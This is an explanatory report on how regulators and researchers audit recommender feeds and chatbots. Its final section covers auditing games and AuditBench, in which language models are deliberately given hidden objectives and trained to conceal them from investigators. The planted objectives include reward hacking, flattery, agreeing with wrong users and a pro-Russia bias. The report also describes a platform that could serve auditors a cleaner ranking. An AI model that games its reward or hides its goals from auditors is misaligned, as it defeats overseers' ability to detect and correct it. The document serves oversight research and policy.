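# Regulatory audits of AI systems' learned objectives and unspecified side effects

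## What would a regulator be auditing?

A regulatory audit of an AI system checks whether the system or its maker meets a stated requirement, and is done by someone other than the team that built the system. The hardest questions concern two kinds of software with enormous numbers of users, recommender systems and chatbots. A recommender system selects and orders what each user sees on a service such as Facebook or TikTok. As the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains, it therefore largely determines who hears a person who speaks online. A chatbot answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language. Companies train both by picking a quantity that computers can measure, such as clicks, viewing time or users' ratings, and automatically adjusting the software until that quantity rises. It is much harder to measure whether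 the feed leaves people better informed or the chatbot leaves them better advised.

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok had breached the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services and to undergo audits. The finding concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system. *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, describes this as the first enforcement action to target a platform's harmful architecture instead of illegal content, data protection or competition. An auditor of such architecture can go wrong at the outset by confusing what the makers want, what they train the system to increase, and what it actually does.

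### Intention, training signal and learned objective

These differed at Facebook in 2018. That January, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people", above all between friends and family. This was at least the public part of the makers' intention. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, describe a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

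To act on that intention, Facebook's staff devised a point system for "meaningful social interactions". A like earned one point. A reaction emoji, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP earned thirty, with multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook then arranged the feed to produce as many points as possible. The points were its training signal, the quantity that engineers train or tune a system to increase. When that quantity is how much, how long or how often people use the service, the practice is called engagement optimisation.

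A system's learned objective is what it actually tends to bring about after training, which an observer could establish by watching it. The term does not imply that the software wants anything. Facebook's own data scientists observed their system and concluded that the heavy weight on reshared material made angry voices louder. Publishers and political parties were turning their posts toward outrage because it drew comments.

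A little arithmetic makes clear how a formula with no term for anger can favour it. For each viewer and each candidate post, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability of every action the viewer might take. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × probability)

This example uses Facebook's points as the weights, without the multipliers, and made-up probabilities for two posts that compete for the top of one person's feed.

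| Predicted action | Weight | Friend's holiday photo | Stranger's political insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Score | | 1.50 | 1.95 |

The photo scores 0.40 + 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.50 and the insult scores 0.05 + 0.40 + 1.50 = 1.95, so the insult ranks first, although this viewer is eight times as likely to like the photo. Cutting the weight on comments from 30 to 10 reverses the order, with the photo at 1.10 and the insult at 0.95, even though the posts and the viewer are the same. The two tie at a weight of 15. Whatever the weight, the formula scores a furious comment the same as a kind one.

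Facebook does not seem to have rewarded anger on purpose. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported in the Washington Post that from 2017 Facebook's ranking had valued emoji reactions at five times a like. The Cato Institute objected that this weight covered all the emojis, that users chose "love" some 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", and that Facebook later cut the weight on "angry" to zero. The objection is fair for the emojis. But in the memos that Hagey and Horwitz read, Facebook staff put most of the blame on reshares and comments, where no setting distinguishes anger from affection.

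Feeds still work this way. X, formerly Twitter, published its ranking code and weights in August 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, counts about sixty predicted actions, each with its own weight, such as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, and −234 for reporting the post. The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that one viewer will take that action, not by the number of people who have taken it, so the claim that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong. Reports are so rare that only a very large weight would let them affect the score.

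An auditor could read all sixty numbers and still not foresee the result. In an August 2026 post reproduced in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the component that predicts replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", because people reply to what infuriates them. The study that prompted his remark surveyed 715 X users about their values and scored the posts in their feeds against the answers. It found that X was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's stated values than posts that matched them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). When asked, people can often distinguish what engages them from what they value. The young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News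 Curation* (2026) readily separated news that draws engagement from news they thought an ideal feed should put first.

A chatbot trained on user ratings has no such formula to read. Its makers ask people to rate answers, or to pick the better of two, and often train a second model to predict those ratings so that they can score far more answers than people could read. An automatic procedure then adjusts the chatbot's internal numbers, billions of them in a large model, to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Engineers also call these numbers weights, but unlike the feed's comment weight, no single one has a meaning that a person could look up. Suppose that raters slightly prefer answers that agree with them. No engineer writes "agree with the user" anywhere, yet each round of training makes agreement a little more likely, and the finished chatbot may praise a plan that a good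 adviser would talk the user out of. An auditor can turn the feed's comment weight down to 10 and watch the order change, but can't do the same for flattery, because that tendency is spread across the same numbers that produce the chatbot's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry.

Feeds are also partly opaque. X's sixty weights are readable, but they multiply probabilities that come from a trained model. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* (2026), an opinion piece from the media research institute in Hamburg, argues that Elon Musk no longer needs to tell programmers to write his views into the ranking, since it is enough that the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform.

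### Side effects, named and unnamed

A side effect is a consequence of a system's operation that its training signal neither rewards nor penalises. Mosseri's announcement predicted one, saying that publishers could expect less reach and referral traffic as friends and family got more room. In the first half of 2018, BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% from the previous six months and Breitbart's by 46%, according to Comscore data cited by Hagey and Horwitz. The point system had no term for publishers' traffic.

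An unspecified side effect is one that no rule, test or risk list has named in advance. The January announcement did not address the conduct of political parties. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that the social media team of one Polish party had estimated that 80% of its posts were negative, up from half, and had explicitly attributed the shift to the new algorithm. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. The figure is the party's own estimate, and a party has reason to blame someone else for its tone. But a dashboard of likes and comments would not have included it, and Facebook learned of it because its staff asked. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, told the Journal that the platform had grown so complex that Facebook did not understand how the change might backfire.

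One familiar side effect of chatbots is that users lose practice. A student gives a well-made essay the same high rating whether or not they could have written it alone. Unspecified side effects are harder to illustrate, because naming one specifies it. But one could arise if thousands of tenants asked the same chatbot to draft complaints to their housing office, and officials started to discount every letter in that style. Each tenant would have been satisfied with the draft, and testing single conversations would reveal nothing wrong.

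Compulsive use fits the definition less neatly, because a signal that counts minutes rewards the compulsion itself, though the lost sleep that follows is a side effect. Negreiro and Anaç point out that the words "addictive design" do not appear in the DSA. The Commission applied the law to TikTok through broad categories of risk, including risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. These categories can cover harms that legislators never listed.

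### Procedures, outputs and effects

Auditors of a company's procedures check whether it looked for risks, tested for them and acted on what it found. The Commission read TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and replies to its questions, and concluded that the company had disregarded important indicators of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. The Commission could reach that conclusion without proving that any particular child had slept badly. That is an advantage of this kind of audit, but the audit can also miss a harmful product if the company keeps excellent records.

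Other auditors examine outputs, such as the posts a feed ranks highly or the answers a chatbot gives. The study of X users compared what people value with what X served them. Such an audit can miss harm that builds up over many items, each of which might be innocuous. Negreiro and Anaç put average TikTok use at 137 minutes a day, up from 27 in 2019, and the Commission identified the harm as prolonged use that people struggle to control.

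Regulators ultimately care about effects on people, which are the hardest to establish because an auditor needs a baseline to compare the system with, such as a chronological feed. Facebook had such a baseline. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin for Gizmodo, describes a May 2018 presentation entitled "Is Ranking Good?", in which an employee wrote that people like ranked feeds more than chronological ones and that use drops at once wherever Facebook switches ranking off. The same employee argued that ranking had devalued friendship by removing nearly all the downside of adding people whose posts one would seldom see, and colleagues disagreed in the comments. Whether the drop in use counts for or against ranking depends on which effect the auditor has decided to measure. Facebook's spokesman also told the Journal that partisan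 divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed, and only a comparison, ideally an experiment, can separate the platform's share from the rest.

### What an auditor can see

Black-box access means being able only to give a system inputs and observe its outputs. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, show how far that can go when the rule has the form "the feed should be similar for these two users". Suppose that a regulation requires medical articles about COVID-19 to be similar for left-leaning and right-leaning people. The auditor invents two users who differ only in their politics, runs the platform's filter on both, and receives m articles for each. From each set the auditor estimates θ, the parameters of the distribution that the articles came from. The platform fails if

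(θ₁ − θ₂)ᵀ I(θ₁) (θ₁ − θ₂) ≥ (2/m) × χ²(1 − ε)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two estimates, I is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely a sample can estimate θ, χ² is a cut-off from the chi-squared distribution, and ε is the highest rate of false accusations the auditor will accept. In the simplest case, each article is described by a single number, such as how strongly it favours vaccination, with a known standard deviation. With 50 articles per user and ε at 5%, the platform fails the audit if the two averages differ by at least about 0.39 standard deviations. With 200 articles per user, the threshold falls to about 0.20.

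Cen and Shah prove that if a platform passes the audit, then with large enough samples nobody could tell from a user's decisions which of the two feeds the user had seen. The auditor needs no personal data and does not have to know what the platform is maximising. But someone must first write the rule, and it must concern a difference between users, so a feed that made left-leaning and right-leaning people equally unhappy would pass.

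White-box access means being able to inspect a system's internals, such as its weights, training data or activations (the numbers that pass through a model while it works). X has published some of its system's internals. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers dismissed the January 2026 release as little help in understanding the site. The August release was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one and included the ranking weights. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes an X executive as saying that outsiders could run the ranker themselves. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the systems that use Grok, an AI model, to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that spammers would exploit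 them. Commenters on Slashdot worried that nobody outside X can confirm that the published code is the code that runs.

Published weights also go out of date. Mick, a user who follows X's releases, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" changed from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December. A company's account of a change also needs checking against the code. Bier said that X had given the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, but on JOPR's reading the code adds 15 to a base weight of 5, which makes the new weight four times the old one. White-box access to a chatbot gives auditors a much larger model that is harder to interpret, and researchers are still working out how to find a hidden objective inside one.

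### Who does the looking

The people with the best access to a system are usually the least free to act on what they see. Facebook's integrity team was separate from the people who ran the ranking. Its data scientists traced part of the trouble to a component that promoted posts likely to be reshared in long chains, and in spring 2020 Facebook removed it for civic and health content. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, proposed going further and recorded Mark Zuckerberg's answer as "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the point system whose side effects the team was trying to reduce, and any remedy now had to avoid materially lowering it.

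A hired audit firm is outside that chain of command, but the company pays its fee and, unless a law provides otherwise, decides what it may see. Regulators can demand internal data, as the Commission did of TikTok, but they need staff who know what to ask for, and that inquiry took almost two years to produce provisional findings. Academics choose their own questions but generally have black-box access or less. For the study of X, researchers asked volunteers to install a browser extension that collected their feeds. Much of what outsiders know about Facebook's ranking came from documents that Frances Haugen, a product manager, gave to Congress in 2021, rather than from an audit.

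## How can an auditor measure what a feed does to its users?

An auditor with no legal powers and no help from the company can open an account on X or YouTube and record what the platform shows that account. To learn what the platform shows real people, the auditor needs volunteers. Software on the volunteers' computers can change what they see there, but changing what they see on their phones as well usually requires the company's cooperation. More access generally allows firmer conclusions about cause, but researchers disagree about how to interpret even the experiments with the most access.

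### Automated test accounts

In this kind of audit, researchers write a program that opens accounts and gives each one an invented character. One account might watch only left-wing news and another only right-wing news, while the program records what the platform recommends to each. Because the researchers control everything the accounts do, they can make two accounts differ in only one respect and attribute any consistent difference between the feeds to it. They also need to run identical accounts side by side. Even these rarely receive the same feed, and the difference between their feeds shows how much variation is due to chance.

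In 2023 Haroon and colleagues published an audit of YouTube that used 100,000 such accounts. YouTube recommended videos that matched the politics of an account's viewing history. For right-leaning accounts, the match grew closer as the program followed one recommendation after another. The researchers did not find that the videos grew meaningfully more extreme along the way.

An audit that uses a program in place of a user measures what the platform offers, but not how it affects a person's sleep, mood or opinions. The results also depend on how the program behaves. One that always plays the next recommended video can reach videos that few people see, and one that never searches or subscribes will miss routes that people do use. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, point out that many observers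 once expected YouTube's recommendations to lead people down "rabbit holes" to extreme channels. Later studies found that viewers often reached those channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

### Feeds that users donate

In a data donation, users let researchers copy what a platform has shown them, often through a browser extension. Milli and colleagues used an extension in February 2023 to audit Twitter (now X) with 806 American users they had recruited. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen for each person, and covered the page so that participants couldn't read them before the rating began. At the same time, the researchers requested from Twitter the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Each participant then rated all the tweets, about twenty, in shuffled order for how angry, sad, anxious or happy the writer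 seemed, how the tweet made the participant feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

This design compares two feeds for the same person at the same moment, so it separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom the person chose to follow. If a study only found angry tweets in people's feeds, an auditor could not tell whether the ranking had promoted them or the users had sought out angry accounts.

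The ranked tweets were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations, measured against the spread of ratings in the chronological feed. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their opponents and 0.08 better about their own side. Among political tweets alone, the gap in the writers' anger widened to 0.75.

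Overall, people wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking kept people on the site longer, so a company that judged by time spent would have concluded that users preferred the ranked feed.

The researchers also built a third feed from the answers. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. A feed that gives people what they say they want may therefore still favour their side. However, the pool of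 tweets was small and Twitter's ranking had chosen about half of it, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to show. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility without showing readers more tweets from their own side.

The volunteers were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Of the volunteers, 53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey. They rated tweets one at a time instead of scrolling past them. They reported their feelings straight after each tweet, so the study can't show whether those feelings last until the next day or until an election.

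Twitter offered a second feed for comparison. Where nobody has recorded an alternative, an auditor can compare a feed with a forecast of it. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) does this for three changes to Facebook's ranking. A statistical model uses people's feeds from before a change to predict what they would have seen without it, and the difference from what they actually saw is the estimated effect. The shift in the political share of feeds was immediate, large and lasting, but the estimated effect on the number of political posts stayed below 1%. The share must have shifted mainly because the number of other posts changed. An auditor who measured only one of these two quantities would have reported either a large effect or almost none. The estimate can also include the effects of other events at the time, such as an election campaign.

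### Reordering a live feed

An auditor has to change a feed to find out whether it changes its users. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that did this on X without the company's help. A browser extension intercepted posts before they reached the user's screen and sent them to the researchers' server. A language model picked out the political posts and counted how many of eight attitudes each expressed, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisanship. The server marked every post that expressed at least four, rearranged the feed and sent it back, which made the first load about three seconds slower than usual.

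In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day study. The researchers left the feeds alone for three days, then ran two experiments over the next seven, each with its own control group. In one, they pushed the marked posts far down people's feeds, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, they inserted extra marked posts, which raised exposure by 23%.

Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). People who had seen fewer of the posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. These estimates are uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect to about three years of the long-run rise in American partisan hostility. They measured the effects only a day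 after the experiment ended, so the comparison doesn't show how long the effects last. The changes in anger and sadness that people had reported while scrolling no longer showed up in the final survey.

About 74% of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, which makes it less likely that participants tailored their answers to please the researchers. The researchers also found no measurable change in how often people visited, reshared or liked posts. But they recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and reached them only on computers.

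The experiment is good evidence that such posts make people feel colder towards their opponents. It doesn't establish that X's ranking shows users more of them than another ranking would. Among political posts, the marked ones drew no more engagement than moderate ones, though political posts as a whole drew more than non-political posts.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a similar extension for up to six months around the 2024 US election, on Facebook, Reddit and X together. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives ranked posts higher if a classifier scored them as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. Another two replaced political posts, one with posts that defied party stereotypes and the other with posts likely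 to interest both Republicans and Democrats. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

Taken together, the five alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees. They reduced an overall index of polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations, which is very little. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, and they reported slightly fewer good experiences. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

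Only 3,739 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension answered the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that those who left differed from those who stayed. People who mostly scrolled on a phone also had little exposure to the new ranking. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking, partly because people who post for a living would adapt to it. This is plausible, but no browser experiment can test it, because those people would still be writing for the platform's own ranking.

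### Switching the ranking off, and on

Platforms can change the feed on every device. During the 2020 US election, Meta let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Guess and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not measurably change. Other experiments in the project limited reshares, posts from like-minded sources and political advertising, and also found no effect on polarisation, according to Stray and colleagues.

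But Meta changed the ranked feed while the experiment ran, introducing emergency measures around the vote to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues argued that these measures had reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, which the control group was using. A reader could conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does, when the experiment had partly tested an emergency version of that ranking. The original research team replied and stood by its findings.

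Random assignment protects the comparison. Both groups lived through the same weeks, so the difference between them reflects a real difference between the two feeds at that time. The criticism is sound, but it applies to how far the result extends to Facebook in a normal month. An auditor who relies on a platform's experiment needs a dated log of every ranking change made while it ran, because the control group's algorithm may have changed several times.

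*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers another reason why switching a ranking off might reveal nothing. In 2023 X let every user choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed, so the researchers needed no cooperation from the company. They paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before it began, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching in either direction. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between those who switched feeds and those who stayed.

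| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. Neither switch changed people's party or their hostility towards the other party. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift quickly, while political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

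Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry partly to whom people follow. X's ranking promoted conservative posts and demoted those of traditional news outlets. People newly exposed to it began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after switching the ranking off, so their chronological feeds then carried the activists' posts.

The people who began on the chronological feed had left X's default setting, so they may differ from most users, and there were only about 1,200 of them. Some effects are barely distinguishable from zero, such as the one on continued use of X, whose interval runs from 0.7 to 9.7 points. X has also changed its ranking since 2023. The asymmetry still matters for auditors because they usually examine feeds that people have used for years. If a ranking changes people mostly when they first use it, an audit that switches it off later will miss the change.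 A better test would randomly assign new users to a feed from their first day, but in practice only the platform can arrange that.

Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on hostility between parties, whereas Piccardi and colleagues did, but the two teams changed different things. Piccardi's team removed nine in ten of the marked posts from the feeds of people who see a fair amount of politics. Gauthier's team swapped one feed for another, and both feeds presumably carried such posts. X's ranking may therefore do little to party hostility overall, while a ranking designed to reduce hostility could reduce it a little. A regulator might ask whether a feed is worse than a simple alternative, or whether the company could cheaply make it better. On the present evidence about party hostility, the feed could well be no worse than a simple alternative, and the company could well be able to improve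 it cheaply.

### Testing a feed against a rule

Unlike these studies, the test that Cen and Shah propose for pairs of invented users ends in a pass or a fail. It limits how often a compliant platform fails but not how often the auditor misses a violation, which favours the platform whenever evidence is thin. The auditor can repeat the test on many pairs and decide in advance what share of them may fail.

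The test compares posts, but it is meant to protect people's decisions, which the auditor never observes. Cen and Shah therefore consider a hypothetical "most gullible user", who believes exactly what the posts imply. A reader who has firm prior convictions or only skims the headlines would be less influenced by the same feed. Under Cen and Shah's assumptions, if switching between the two feeds would not change the most gullible user's decisions, it would not change anyone else's.

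A rule about pairs still requires someone to decide which content should be similar for which users. That is hard in the United States, where the First Amendment protects most speech and a law called Section 230 shields platforms from liability for what their users post. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) therefore replaces the second user with a second feed for the same user, called the baseline feed, which consists of content that the person has agreed to see. The test works as follows.

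1. The auditor invents a user and obtains two feeds of equal length, one from the platform's ranking and one from a baseline algorithm. By default, the baseline algorithm picks at random from the posts of friends and of accounts and pages that the user follows.
2. The auditor shuffles the two feeds so that neither carries a label.
3. For each feed, the auditor estimates the parameters of the distribution that the posts came from, such as the average and the spread of their political slant.
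4. The auditor measures the gap between the two sets of estimates twice, weighting it by the Fisher information of each feed in turn. The platform fails if either result exceeds the threshold from Cen and Shah's test, with α as the accepted rate of false accusations for one invented user.

The auditor repeats these steps for each invented user, and the platform fails the audit if it fails any one test. To limit the overall chance of a false accusation, the auditor must lower α as the number of users grows. For example, with 100 users and an overall limit of 5%, each test must run at 0.05%, which makes each test more lenient.

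The framework assumes that each post is an independent draw from one distribution. Real rankings often break this assumption, for instance by spacing out similar posts. The framework also assumes that the platform gives the auditor black-box access to both its ranking and the baseline algorithm.

Cen and colleagues define the cost of compliance in terms of whatever a platform pursues, such as revenue or engagement. It is the best result the platform could achieve without the audit minus the best result it could achieve while passing. They prove that this cost is zero under certain conditions. Suppose a platform's revenue depends on the average slant of a feed but not on its variety. A more varied feed has lower Fisher information, so a given gap between averages counts for less in the audit. In the test with two invented users, the platform composes both feeds, so it can keep the profitable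 averages and add variety to both until it passes. The audit then gives it a reason to mix viewpoints instead of building echo chambers.

This argument is weaker for the baseline version, because the platform cannot add variety to the baseline. Suppose each feed has 30 posts, α is 1%, the slant's average and variance are both unknown, and chance variation is ignored. If the two feeds are equally varied, the platform passes as long as their averages differ by no more than 0.78 baseline standard deviations. If the platform's feed has 30% less variance than the baseline, the limit falls to 0.60. But if it has 50% more variance, the limit is 0.70, because the difference in variety itself now counts against the platform. Adding variety helps until the feed is about as varied as the baseline, and beyond that it tends to hurt. In Cen and colleagues' simulations of this case, more varied feeds also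 passed more easily so long as their variance stayed close to the baseline's.

The baseline framework would not address some harms. If a person follows pages that spread conspiracy theories, the baseline feed will contain those theories, and a compliant feed generally will too. Cen and colleagues accept this limitation in order to respect users' choices, and they recommend using other rules alongside the framework.

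### When the platform can recognise the auditor

Both versions of the test assume that the auditor receives the same feeds as everyone else. But the platform provides the channel through which the invented users reach the ranking, and a dishonest platform could connect that channel to a more careful ranking. Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, point out that a test of one moment also lets an uncooperative platform comply only while the auditor is looking. The auditor would have to keep repeating the test indefinitely.

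One proposed test covers a period of time. The platform gives the auditor anonymous records of the feeds it showed to a set of users, along with reference feeds built without regard to its commercial motives. The test uses a model in which each piece of content can depend on the one before. The auditor estimates how far each user's beliefs after seeing the platform's feed would have differed from their beliefs after seeing the reference feed, adds up the results, and checks the total against a limit.

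Summing over users also means the auditor no longer judges a feed by the most gullible user, which Huleihel and Refael consider a poor standard. This user may be more gullible than any real person, in which case the auditor will raise too many false alarms. The standard would also treat a slight shift in this one user's opinion as a violation, which leaves everyone else no room to change their minds gradually. The objection is reasonable, but Cen and Shah chose to test individual pairs because a rule about average behaviour can produce good results for most people and bad ones for a minority. If a feed steered one teenager in a thousand towards material about self-harm, an average over all users would barely change.

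Testing over time makes it harder for a platform to behave well only for the auditor, but the auditor still relies on records that the platform supplies. Cen and Shah also mention that their test could be abused because it works on numerical descriptions of posts. Someone could design those descriptions so that the rule has no effect, for instance by leaving out the quality that the rule concerns.

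An auditor could check all of this against feeds donated by volunteers. The auditor would collect the feeds at unannounced times, describe the posts independently, and use the same statistical test to compare them with the feeds the platform supplied for similar invented users. A large difference would show the auditor where to investigate, but it would not prove deceit, since invented users lack the long histories of real ones. To evade this check, the platform would have to recognise the volunteers and alter their feeds too.

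### Choosing the baseline

Chronological order is the usual baseline because it is simple to describe and leaves the company little discretion. Milli and colleagues chose it partly because any Twitter user could select it. But a chronological feed differs from what people would see if the ranking had never existed. People tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, as Gauthier and colleagues found on X, so some of the ranking's influence carries over into the chronological feed. People who post for attention also write what the ranking rewards, and their posts appear in both feeds. Both effects tend to make a ranking look less harmful than it is.

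Chronological order has its own biases, towards new posts and towards accounts that post often. An account that posts twenty times a day fills twenty times as many places as one that posts once. The default baseline of Cen and colleagues, a random draw from everything that friends and followed accounts have posted, does not favour new posts but still favours frequent posters. In the 2020 experiments, the chronological feed exposed people to more untrustworthy content than the ranked feed did, so an auditor concerned with misinformation would judge the ranked feed more favourably than an auditor concerned with anger would.

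The comparison can also change from month to month. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate what would happen if every user had a chronological feed showing only accounts they had already retweeted. Engagement falls by 1.5 retweets per user on average but rises in about a third of the months, so an auditor who looked at a single month could get the direction of the effect wrong. The chronological feed also spreads people's attention more evenly over the accounts they already follow.

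Auditors can use other baselines to answer different questions. Comparing the feed with one built from users' stated preferences shows whether the ranking serves what people say they want, though in Milli and colleagues' study the stated-preference feed may have reinforced people's attachment to their own side. Comparing it with the company's previous ranking shows whether a change made matters worse, but a company that started with a harmful ranking could still pass. A regulator should name the baseline before the audit begins, since a company that chooses after seeing the results will be tempted to pick the most flattering one.

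An auditor can't measure the effect of some features, such as the infinite scroll in the TikTok case, by reordering posts, because a chronological feed can also scroll forever. To measure how much sleep users lose to infinite scroll, the auditor would have to compare it with a version of the service whose feed stops.

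## Can an auditor find out what a language model has learned to pursue?

An auditor can reorder a feed and watch what changes, but a language model, the kind of software behind a chatbot, has no list to reorder. It writes different text for every person and question, and its learned objective may affect only a few conversations. An auditor who finds nothing wrong therefore can't tell whether the model is harmless or the search missed a problem. To measure how well such searches work, researchers build a model whose objective they already know.

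### The auditing game

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a concerning objective, and other teams investigate the model without knowing what the first team did. Because the first team knows the answer, it can check whether the other teams' findings are correct.

Marks and colleagues (2025) proposed this method in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They implanted the objective of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training in ways the score's designers did not intend. For example, if the model that predicts raters' judgements overrated long answers, a reward-hacking chatbot would pad its replies.

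The researchers implanted the objective using synthetic documents, which are texts that a language model writes to order. The documents described the behaviour instead of demonstrating it. The researchers also trained the model to withhold the objective from questioners who tried to extract it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that then investigated found the hidden objective.

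That is encouraging, but one game with four teams gives only a rough estimate. People who have learned the answer can't play again, and few people have the skills to play at all. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the same game to an AI agent that could play repeatedly. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internals. It found the objective in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

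If the runs were independent and the pooling always kept a correct answer, pooling four runs would give a success rate of about 43%, since 1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43. The researchers pooled many, so the agents probably tended to miss the same things, or the pooling failed to pick out the right answer from the wrong ones. A regulator can't count on fixing a weak audit by repeating it. The researchers had also developed the agent on the same game, so both rates may overstate its ability.

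### AuditBench

A technique that works on one model may fail on another. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours are faults a consumer chatbot might have, such as flattering users, agreeing with them when they are wrong, or steering conversations towards emotional attachment. Others appear only in particular circumstances. One set of models favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another responds to Anthropic researchers only with praise and to everyone else normally.

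The researchers started from Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta lets anyone download, and implanted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. One version learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour. The other learned from 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional tests in which the behaviour had appeared. The researchers then used two methods to train each version not to reveal its behaviour, which produced 56 models in total. The milder method trained the model on examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stricter method also penalised answers that did.

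The investigator was an AI agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it submitted ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. This rule is generous because a regulator who received ten allegations, nine of them false, would still have to work out which one was true.

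### Interviewing the model

The simplest technique is to ask the model. Before the researchers trained the models to hide anything, those that had learned their behaviour from documents disclosed it in response to about 51% of probing prompts, and those that had learned it from conversations did so for about 9%. After the stricter training to hide it, these rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

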